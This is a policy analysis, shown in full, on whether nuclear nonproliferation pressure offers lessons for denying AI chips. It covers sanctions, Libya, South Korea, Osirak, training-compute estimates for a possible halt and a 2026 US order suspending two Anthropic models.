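The sample is more informative about acceleration. If denial usually made programs finish sooner, at least some of the poor countries that faced heavy denial should have finished quickly, but Pakistan and North Korea were among the slowest to succeed. The data from seventeen programs still don't rule out a smaller effect at one stage of one program, such as Iran's decision in 2010 to enrich its own uranium to 20 percent.

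## When has pressure stopped a program or kept one from starting?

Hymans's list of seventeen weapons projects leaves out every government that considered a bomb and decided against it, and pressure may have most of its effect on those governments.

Pressure has helped end a few programs, and there is decent evidence that it kept others from starting. It worked best on governments that relied heavily on the country applying it and had made little progress toward a bomb. It worked poorly against isolated governments that feared for their survival. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq seems to have responded by starting a nuclear weapons program.

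### Why sanctions may look weaker than they are

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Brown University, reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the next three decades. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he attributes much of the decline to the threat of American sanctions.

His argument starts with the Symington and Glenn amendments of 1976 and 1977, the American laws that later put Pakistan's aid at risk. After they passed, a friendly government could no longer hope that Washington would overlook a weapons program and had to expect a penalty, which would hurt more if the country relied on the United States for trade, aid, weapons or troops. Governments that relied on it heavily therefore no longer started programs. Those that went ahead mostly had little to lose, so American sanctions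 fell on the governments least likely to give in.

Suppose twenty governments want a bomb, and twelve of them rely on the United States. The threat puts off all twelve. The other eight go ahead, Washington sanctions them, and one gives up. Anyone who counts only the sanctions will see one success in eight, although American policy has stopped thirteen governments out of twenty. (The numbers are invented.)

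The real success rate is about as low as in this example. Miller found that sanctions stopped a program under way in only three of 22 cases. He thinks they can still work if a government underestimated them when it started its program. South Korea and Taiwan began their programs before 1976, when the threat of sanctions was still weak, and Iraq and Iran later faced penalties from many countries at once.

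Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. The dissertation on which the article is based (Miller 2014) concludes that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to seek a bomb once the sanctions policy was in place, and that this largely explains the fall in new programs. In Saunders and colleagues' discussion of his later book, Miller notes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s.

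The size of the decline depends on which start dates one uses for the programs. North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria all started programs in about 1980 or later, so there were more than a couple. But none of the four relied on the United States, so they fit Miller's pattern.

It is harder to show that the threat of sanctions caused it. American troops give Washington something to take away, but they also protect the country that hosts them, so its government may have less need for a bomb. Protection can't be the whole explanation, though, because many allies had American troops long before 1976.

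Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, points out that the NPT came into force only six years before the sanctions laws, so some of the effect that Miller attributes to the laws may have come from the treaty. Miller answers that the treaty was not enough by itself to prevent new programs, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started them between 1970 and 1976. He also finds that joining the treaty and depending on the United States each made a country less likely to seek a bomb.

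Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at the same time as the laws. Miller doubts that export controls explain much, because the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European suppliers all belonged to the group and he sees no reason its controls would stop only America's friends. But America's friends bought most of their reactors and fuel from the United States, Canada and Western Europe, so they had the most to lose if those suppliers refused to sell. Miller's own *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* makes the related point that countries with civilian nuclear programs are no more likely than others to seek a bomb, partly because the programs attract monitoring and partly because they make sanctions more painful.

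Jayita Sarkar, a historian of India's nuclear program, questions whether the threat was credible, because Washington made exceptions for India and Pakistan. Miller concedes the exceptions but thinks policy still changed a great deal. Before 1980, America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. He knows of no clear case since then in which a European government backed such a sale. This is good evidence that American pressure worked on suppliers, but it also strengthens the case that tighter supply helped cause the decline.

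The biggest gap in the evidence is what the governments were thinking. Macdonald observes that Miller mostly infers this from what they did, and he agrees that more documents from their side would help. The threat of losing American support probably kept some governments from starting a program, but nobody can say how many.

### How the NPT gained Italy, South Korea and Japan

The evidence is much better for three governments that were threatened with technology denial in the two years after India's 1974 test. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, O'Mahoney (2020) uses declassified documents to trace how the United States and Canada got Italy, South Korea and Japan to ratify the NPT. All three had signed the treaty years earlier, but it did not bind them until they ratified it.

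India's test at first made Italy and Japan less likely to ratify the treaty. It strengthened officials there who wanted to keep the option of a bomb, or who saw little point in a treaty that seemed to be failing. Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said in June 1974 that ratification was "under serious reconsideration". The United States had also just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified, so Japanese opponents of ratification could argue that a country didn't need to join the treaty to get nuclear fuel.

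Until then the United States had not really applied pressure. President Nixon said in 1969 that he wanted "no arm twisting" over the treaty. In January 1972 he told Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, that Japan might take its time with the treaty to keep any potential enemy worried, then asked him to forget the remark. He and Henry Kissinger wanted China to be unsure whether Japan would build a bomb. Kissinger told Sato a year later that this was still the policy.

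Five days after India's test, Kissinger ordered a review. At a meeting that August, his officials had to persuade him that pressing countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty was worth the trouble. Fred Ikle, who ran the US arms-control agency, wanted to concentrate on Italy and Japan because they were close to a decision. The officials also discussed making nuclear supplies depend on treaty membership. Canada went further in December 1974, when it announced much stricter export rules and said it would make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified the treaty.

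Italy was especially vulnerable to pressure because the oil embargo of 1973 had left it short of energy. It wanted to build four nuclear power stations with American credit and run reactors on Canadian uranium. In January 1975 Ikle warned an Italian diplomat that Congress might endanger both nuclear cooperation and the credit. When Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March, the Canadians promised only that they would consider Italy's request for uranium after it ratified the treaty. Italy asked for a waiver that would let it accept safeguards without joining the treaty, but its partners refused. The Italian Senate approved ratification on 23 April 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro explained that the countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

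South Korea wanted a power reactor and a research reactor from Canada. Until the end of 1974, its diplomats at the IAEA responded to any mention of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with "little more than blank stare", according to the American ambassador there. On 6 January 1975, Canada's foreign minister wrote to Seoul that it could have the power reactor only if it ratified the treaty. Within weeks the diplomats were asking how NPT safeguards worked, and on 26 February a Canadian official learned that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify.

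Park had already decided to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty when a US senator moved, on 7 March, to hold up a reactor loan to South Korea. Many scholars have nonetheless credited Congress with the decision. South Korea ratified on 23 April.

Japan took longest, ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1976. American officials hinted that members would find it easier to get nuclear supplies, and the new suppliers' group alarmed Japanese industry. Kissinger and President Ford also had to assure Japan several times that they wanted it to ratify, because opponents were still quoting what Nixon had told Sato.

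Canada's threat was probably decisive in South Korea, which had shown almost no interest in the treaty before. In Italy it seems to have moved the decision from hostile diplomats to ministers who were worried about electricity. American telegrams from the time support Moro's account, though he had a reason to blame foreigners for an unpopular choice. In Japan the threat was only one factor; the government was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections and recovering from Nixon's advice. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved ratification before India's test, although some accounts credit American pressure for it.

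Neither Canada nor the United States had to carry out its threats, so a list of embargoes would leave out this episode. The threats worked because the two countries were still selling, or about to sell, something the others badly wanted. Canada had ended its nuclear help to India in 1976, so it no longer had this leverage when it pressed India again in 1979 to accept full-scope safeguards, and India refused.

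Ratification was also a fairly small concession. Italy and Japan had no weapons programs to give up. South Korea had one, but joining the treaty did not end it.

### Allies that stopped: South Korea and Taiwan

Park had been taking steps towards a bomb since 1970, as the United States withdrew from Vietnam and seemed to be losing interest in the region. By late 1973 he had a plan to spend $2 billion building a weapons capability within ten years. American officials learned of it in November 1974 and decided to apply pressure slowly and in private to avoid damaging the alliance. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant in January 1976, and the weapons program ended that December. O'Mahoney, citing earlier research, attributes the program's end to American threats and the engineers' failure to make significant progress.

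In South Korea, denial and the threat of punishment probably worked together. Without the French reprocessing plant, South Korea had no easy way to get plutonium, and the program was no longer worth a dispute with the United States, which protected the country from North Korea. Pakistan lost a French reprocessing plant two years later and carried on, but it already had a centrifuge project and had no ally it trusted to defend it against India.

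Taiwan depended on the United States just as heavily, for weapons and for protection against China. It promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, and the Americans then made it accept tighter limits on its research, but Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed weapons work in the 1980s. In 1988 one of them, who had been spying for the CIA, left for the United States with details of the program, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

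American pressure on Taiwan worked twice, but the first time the effect didn't last. Between the two episodes, in 1979, the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan to recognise the government in Beijing, which gave Taiwan a new reason to doubt American protection. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats all along and continued its program because it expected abandonment anyway, or because it thought it could hide the work.

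### Libya's bargain

Libya gave up its program even though it did not depend on the United States. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government agreed to hand over its centrifuges and the bomb design it had bought from the Khan network. In exchange, the United States lifted most of its sanctions, and Libya resumed normal trade and diplomacy.

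By then, Libya had little to lose by giving up its nuclear program, because some thirty years of poor suppliers, bad management and denial had left it with hardly any working equipment. The UN had imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the bombing of an airliner, and the government badly wanted foreign investment in its oil industry. Critics can fairly say that the sanctions took a very long time to work. Offering to lift them worked much better than using them as punishment had.

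In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi. In New Frontiers' *Nuclear Threats* (2026), the nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog groups Libya with Iraq and Ukraine, which also gave up nuclear weapons or programs and were later invaded or attacked. He thinks other governments may conclude that only nuclear weapons can guarantee their sovereignty. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, describes how Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 war, but crippling sanctions stayed in place and the United States overthrew its government in 2003 anyway. The next government offered a deal like Libya's will probably remember what happened to both countries.

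### Argentina and Brazil

Apart from Iran's 20 percent uranium, Argentina is the best example of denial leading a country to a capability it might not otherwise have had. Argentina ran research reactors on American enriched uranium and had not joined the NPT. The 1978 American law cut off this supply. That year Argentina's military government began building a secret enrichment plant in Patagonia, and in November 1983 it announced that it could enrich uranium.

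But Argentina had another motive. Three years earlier its main rival, Brazil, had agreed to buy a whole nuclear industry from West Germany, including enrichment. The Argentine plant used gaseous diffusion, an old method that consumes a great deal of electricity, and it never produced much. The embargo may well have led Argentina to learn enrichment sooner, but this brought it only slightly closer to a bomb.

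Brazil was unhappy with the German technology and the inspections that came with it, so its navy began a secret centrifuge project in the late 1970s. The government announced the project's success in 1987. By then Brazil and Argentina had both replaced their military rulers with civilians, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

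Neither Argentina nor Brazil gave up nuclear technology, and Brazil still enriches uranium. Outside pressure doesn't explain the timing well, because suppliers had been applying it since the 1970s. Changes of government mattered more, and it helped that the two countries had not fought each other since the nineteenth century. Each mainly needed assurance that the other was not building a bomb, and mutual inspections provided it. Suppliers also gave them a reason to settle, because both wanted easier access to foreign technology.

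### When pressure backfires

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons program but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. According to the summary of her account in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, before the raid Iraq's nuclear work was drifting, political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was badly suited to making bomb material.

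The raid therefore increased both the work Iraq needed to do to get a bomb and the effort it put in. Iraq had been putting so little effort into weapons that working harder could bring a bomb closer, even by a much slower route. Braut-Hegghammer judges that ten years after the raid Iraq stood on the threshold of a weapons capability, despite gross inefficiency. Hymans, who stresses how little bomb material Iraq had produced for its money, would put it further away. On either view, the raid seems to have turned a vague ambition into a large program.

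Osirak is evidence about the effects of bombing a reactor, not of refusing to sell one. Even bombing doesn't always have this effect quickly. Iran has not visibly resumed enrichment since the strikes of June 2025, though inspectors can no longer check.

Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, looks for backfire across all known weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. For each year, she records which of ten foreign policies each state faced, from sanctions and military threats to aid and defence agreements. She then checks whether the state's enrichment and reprocessing plants grew or shrank the following year.

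| Policy | Plants grew, without the policy | Plants grew, with it | Plants shrank, without it | Plants shrank, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear sanctions | 14.4% | 16.4% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Explicit military threats | 14.4% | 23.1% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements | 14.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 12.2% |

Petrovics reads this as a warning against coercion and says sanctions may even be worse than doing nothing, but her numbers don't show that for nuclear sanctions. The higher growth rate amounts to about four extra expansions in 208 years of sanctions. Once she controls for the other policies and the period, the estimated effect is close to zero, and so uncertain that sanctions might have halved or doubled the odds of expansion. The figure for military threats looks alarming but comes from only six expansions.

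Her results for military conflict are firmer. States that had been the target of military action or threats of force had nearly twice the odds of expanding their plants the next year, and nearly three times the odds of cutting back. Some of those cutbacks were presumably the result of bombing. States with cooperation agreements, under which a supplier helps with civilian nuclear power, had about 1.8 times the odds of cutting back.

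That last result supports offers over threats, but the causation could run the other way. Suppliers prefer to sign agreements with governments that are already losing interest in a bomb, and to sanction those that aren't. Petrovics measures the plants a year later, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government's determination usually lasts longer than a year. The study also leaves out governments that never started, and Miller thinks sanctions have most of their effect on those governments. Nor does it test technology denial, because export controls are not among her ten policies.

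*Atomic Backfires*, a recent book edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics, collects research on nuclear policies with harmful side effects. Herzog reviews its findings in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?*. In one chapter, Petrovics finds that threats of sanctions rarely change the course of nuclear programs. This seems to contradict Miller, but a threat that fails against a government already building a bomb can still deter one that is only thinking about it.

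In his chapter on export controls, Daniel Salisbury warns that they can push states to make goods at home, improve their smuggling networks and build closer ties with less careful suppliers. All of this happened to some extent in Pakistan and North Korea, though that doesn't show that either program finished sooner. Herzog himself thinks technology controls "can do a lot for nonproliferation". He also thinks fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people expected in the 1960s partly because policy has worked reasonably well. But he objects that governments concentrate on supply when they should be reducing the fears that make states want a bomb.

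### What separates the successes from the failures

The ratings in this table are rough judgments from the cases above and the histories of the four main programs.

| Country | Reliance on those applying pressure | How far along | Danger it faced | Offer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and Japan | High | No weapons program | Moderate, with American protection | Fuel and reactors | Ratified the NPT |
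| South Korea | Very high | Early | High, with American protection | Alliance and reactors | Stopped in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Very high | Early | High, with uncertain protection | Continued American support | Stopped twice |
| Libya | Low | Little that worked | Moderate | End of sanctions | Gave up in 2003 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Moderate | Able to enrich | Low | Mutual inspection, better trade | Gave up the weapons option |
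| Pakistan | Moderate | Centrifuge project under way | High, no firm protection | Modest aid | Built a bomb |
| North Korea | Low | Reactor running | High | Oil and reactors | Froze plutonium, later built bombs |
| Iraq, 1981 | Low | Drifting | High | None | Started a weapons program |

The clearest difference between the countries that gave in to pressure and those that didn't is how much they depended on the countries applying it. South Korea and Taiwan could not easily replace the United States, and Italy could not quickly replace its uranium suppliers. Pakistan, however, could get money from the Gulf and a bomb design from China. Cutting off supplies also weakens later pressure, because a government that has lost them once will try not to need them again.

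Pressure is more likely to work early, when a program has few plants, jobs or powerful defenders. South Korea gave up its program about two years after the Americans found out about it. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* similarly argues that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour within their first two and a half years. Part of this pattern is a selection effect, because governments that give in easily do so early, and those still holding out later are the stubborn ones. Libya gave in much later, but its program had never got very far.

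A government that expects an invasion will endure great hardship to prevent it. South Korea and Taiwan both had dangerous neighbours, but they also had a protector who might leave if they built a bomb, so fear of invasion was also a reason to stop. Pakistan and North Korea would not have gained protection they trusted by giving up the bomb.

The offer has to be worth more to the government than the program, and the government has to believe that stopping is the only way to get it. Pakistan expected American aid whether or not it stopped. Herzog and the think tank CNAS both worry about the opposite problem, in which a government stops and then gets nothing or is attacked.

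These conditions tend to occur together, because a close ally is usually dependent, protected and likely to be rewarded. A handful of cases can't show how much each condition matters by itself. Dependence does not seem essential, since Libya, Argentina and Brazil settled without it. In 1994 North Korea, the hardest case in the table, was isolated, frightened and already running a reactor, yet it accepted a freeze that lasted eight years.

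## Can AI chips be denied more effectively than nuclear technology?

A few allied governments can withhold advanced AI chips more effectively than the Nuclear Suppliers Group withheld centrifuges. Very few companies can make the chips, and other countries find them extremely hard to copy. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since October 2022. China has spent heavily on replacements and still has far less computing power than its American rivals.

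This success may not carry over to a halt. Chip controls keep China behind partly because the best chips and models keep improving. A halt would set a fixed limit, and a government that wanted to break it would need only enough computing to exceed it. If the limit is low, a fairly small number of old chips would be enough.

### Chips compared with centrifuges

The table compares the two technologies on the features that decided the nuclear cases. The last column is a rough judgment.

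| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI chips | Easier to deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers | Competing exporters, plus smugglers | A few companies in allied countries | Chips |
| Copying | Small teams built basic centrifuges in about two years | China is about four years behind | Chips |
| Visibility | States can hide a plant underground | Satellites can see large data centres but not small ones | Depends on the size |
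| Spread of know-how | American centrifuge reports public since about 1960 | Training methods public, chipmaking skills rare | Chips, but not the methods |
| Civilian demand | Mainly power stations | Almost every industry | Nuclear technology |

The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they need. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026) cites a count by the think tank CNAS in which Nvidia supplied the processors for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all rely on the United States for their security, so Washington has a lot of influence over what their companies sell. To restrict nuclear exports in the 1970s, it had to win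 over France and the Soviet Union.

Chips are also much harder to copy. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has far more money and engineers than the small teams that built basic centrifuges around 1960. Yet according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

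Huawei's main bottlenecks are lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) and memory. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC, which makes many of Huawei's chips, can therefore fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC can for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have comparable machines of its own until after 2030. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the kind that leading AI chips need, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

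The amount of computing a country needs to compete in AI also keeps growing. A centrifuge of 1960s design can still make weapons-grade uranium, and a bomb needs no more uranium today than it did then. But the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate it grows more than a hundredfold in four years, so a country that needs four years to copy a chip will by then have rivals with far more computing than when it started.

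Large data centres are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses commercial satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated each building's power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around it. They worked out which buildings were running partly from coloured smears that moving fans left in the images. Then they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

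Their best estimate is that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, but their 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Satellites also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. A small site would be much harder to find. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would need only about two megawatts.

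The know-how for training models has spread about as widely as the centrifuge reports of the 1960s. Researchers publish their methods, and some companies give away finished models. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023. Once people had downloaded it, no government could take it back. Making advanced chips depends much more on experience inside a few companies, so governments that want to slow AI development abroad concentrate on chips.

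Civilian demand makes chips harder to control than nuclear technology. Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, points out that enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas nearly every part of a modern economy depends on semiconductors. Denying them is therefore expensive for the sellers, and he expects chip companies that lose Chinese customers to lobby for looser rules. A large legal trade also gives smugglers more chips to divert. Customers can also use chips without possessing them by renting time in a foreign data centre, whereas Pakistan could not have rented a centrifuge plant in the Netherlands.

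### How many chips does a training run need?

Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and developers measure its scale in arithmetic operations. One proposal for a halt uses 10^24 operations as its limit. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, well below its rated speed, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run therefore takes:

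10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

That is a month on 1,000 chips or about five years on 16. The next table extends the calculation to larger runs and to two real data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world, with about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

| Operations | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
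| 10^24 | 5 years | 1 month | 9 hours | 40 minutes |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 10 months | 4 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 8 years | 5 weeks | 2.6 days |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 1 year | 26 days |

Horinger would be slower than the table shows, because chips in large clusters spend more time waiting for one another and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The table's times are based on chips working as efficiently in large clusters as in small ones.

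Denial would greatly slow a run of 10^27 operations. Horinger would need about a year for work that Colossus 2 could do in less than a month, which would give other governments time to notice and respond. But denial hardly matters to a country like China for a run at the 10^24 limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, and a month-long run at that limit would occupy about 1,000, or a tenth of one percent. A smaller country with no chip industry would have to import or rent those 1,000 chips, which controls have a much more realistic chance of preventing. Even so, a good smuggler may be able to supply that many, since A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya a plant with 6,000 centrifuges.

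Better algorithms make a fixed limit on computing weaker every year. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year (an illustrative rate), then after five years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.2 × 10^25 operations today. Training that model on 1,000 chips would take a month instead of more than two and a half years. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because a better centrifuge works faster and more cheaply but doesn't reduce the amount of separation needed for a bomb's worth of uranium.

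GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in November 2026, suggests how large such gains can be. It has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. For the same amount of training data, computing rises roughly in line with the number of parameters, so the new design might cut computing to between a quarter and three-eighths of what those larger models need. This is a rough guide, because many models use just some of their parameters at a time.

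Governments would therefore have to lower a limit on operations over time to keep capabilities where they are, or also restrict research on algorithms, which chip denial can't do. A shortage of chips may even give engineers a stronger reason to look for ways to use less computing, though Z.AI would want cheaper models in any case.

### What have the controls done to China?

The Horinger data centre, one of China's largest for AI, is evidence of both substitution and delay. Huawei has filled it with its own chips, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency to American export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has now.

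The substitution has also relied partly on foreign parts. Almost all the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, an older type. A teardown of that chip found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. India's home-built reactors similarly ran partly on smuggled heavy water. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that Huawei will use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026, so Huawei's production over the next two years should show much better what China can do alone.

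DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, is a clearer case of substitution. Its V4.1 Flash model now handles substantial customer traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But serving customers means running a finished model, which is easier to do on weaker chips than training a new one. Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 for the stage of running a model that needs the least memory speed, so the chip could use ordinary memory that Chinese factories already make in quantity. DeepSeek's software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Huawei's chips supplement Nvidia's for now. They still help with training indirectly, because serving customers on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for other work.

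There is some evidence that Chinese chips can substitute for Nvidia's in training too. Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced that it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines in detail. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* argues that large-scale training is what the controls were meant to prevent, and that scarcity rewards companies used to working cheaply. Meituan's announcement suggests that China can train large models without Nvidia, but it doesn't show that Meituan trained its model sooner than it would have on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

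The evidence from rented computing suggests that denying chips mostly causes delay. For years Chinese companies got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began requiring licences for large amounts of such computing. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate this forecast because it would like the rule relaxed, though it also has customers to reassure. It would be unlikely to expect such a delay if Chinese chips could easily replace the ones it rents.

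*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that Z.AI had finished building an enormous data center with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Four months later, a person familiar with the company told The Business Times that the rule on foreign computing could delay its next large model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. If both reports are right, Z.AI still needs foreign chips despite having one of the largest supplies of Chinese chips of any model developer.

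Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have been getting better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers often distill American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this could undercut the chip controls, since it lets a developer build on abilities that someone else paid to create. Distillation has no close nuclear parallel, because a state can't learn to build a centrifuge by buying enriched uranium. Under a halt, developers could still learn from existing models, but they would have no stronger new ones to copy.

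Denial has also coincided with more spending. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James 2026) describes a plan to use Chinese chips for 80 percent of the grid. In the model of work and effort, this is a rise in effort, but only part of it can be a response to denial, because companies and governments everywhere are building data centres and China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022. Chinese factories also can't yet make enough chips to use all the money. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad, but by December the company was offering foreign customers Ascend 950 computing as an online service, according to TechNode. So countries that Washington refuses to supply may gain a second supplier, though probably a small one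 for some years.

China would almost certainly have had more computing power without the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping the controls, but Epoch AI's figures support its calculation. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so Huawei would need more than three years at its 2026 production rate to match three million H200s.

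Denial may, however, have sped up China's progress in making AI chips. The governments that wanted the bomb usually paid for the factories themselves, whereas the Chinese companies that train models would rather buy from Nvidia, and the controls lead them to buy from Huawei instead. That gives Huawei money and practice it might not otherwise have had. But the controls on lithography machines and memory make the chips harder to manufacture, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. Even if Huawei has gained on balance, China's AI developers have had less computing power in the meantime.

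### Switching off a model

In June 2026 the United States tried withholding finished AI models instead of chips. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

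The government worried that hostile users could jailbreak the models, meaning get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

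In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and both models were back the next day. In return for what Bove (2026) calls a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging jailbreaks.

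An American company can cut off a model abroad within hours, as long as it runs the model on its own computers. No nuclear supplier could act that fast. When Canada stopped helping India and Pakistan, their reactors kept running and their engineers had years to find other fuel and parts. But the order also cut off Americans, and it didn't remove anyone's chips or ability to train a model. The government's stated aim was to prevent misuse, not to hold back a particular country's AI program, so the episode is a weak test of deliberate denial.

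Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, said the following week that the shutdown "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant in technology development". PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India* also quotes his admission that India has no chips or platforms of its own, though he thinks it is catching up. Indian officials said similar things about nuclear technology after 1974. But Karandikar's statement does not show extra effort, meaning money or work that India would not otherwise have put in.

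Washington's order may have strengthened the case for India's new program for making semiconductors, but it can't explain why the program exists. The government had already announced it in the last budget, as Sahoo (2026) notes in *Finance Ministry Clears Outlay of Rs 1.25 lakh cr For Semiconductor Mission*. The program looks like a response to the order because of when its funding was approved. The finance ministry cleared 1.25 trillion rupees on 30 June, and the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion in July, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

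India's AI capability is still modest and depends on American companies, which supplied all 38,000 processors in the national AI program's computing facility as of early 2026. In August the government said it was backing 20 proposals for Indian AI models. It had also approved 9.3 million processor-hours of subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all the processors were H100s, those hours would be enough for about thirteen runs of 10^24 operations each. The research program is useful, but India started it in 2024, and these figures don't show that 18 days without two American models made it larger.

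### Will China follow India's path?

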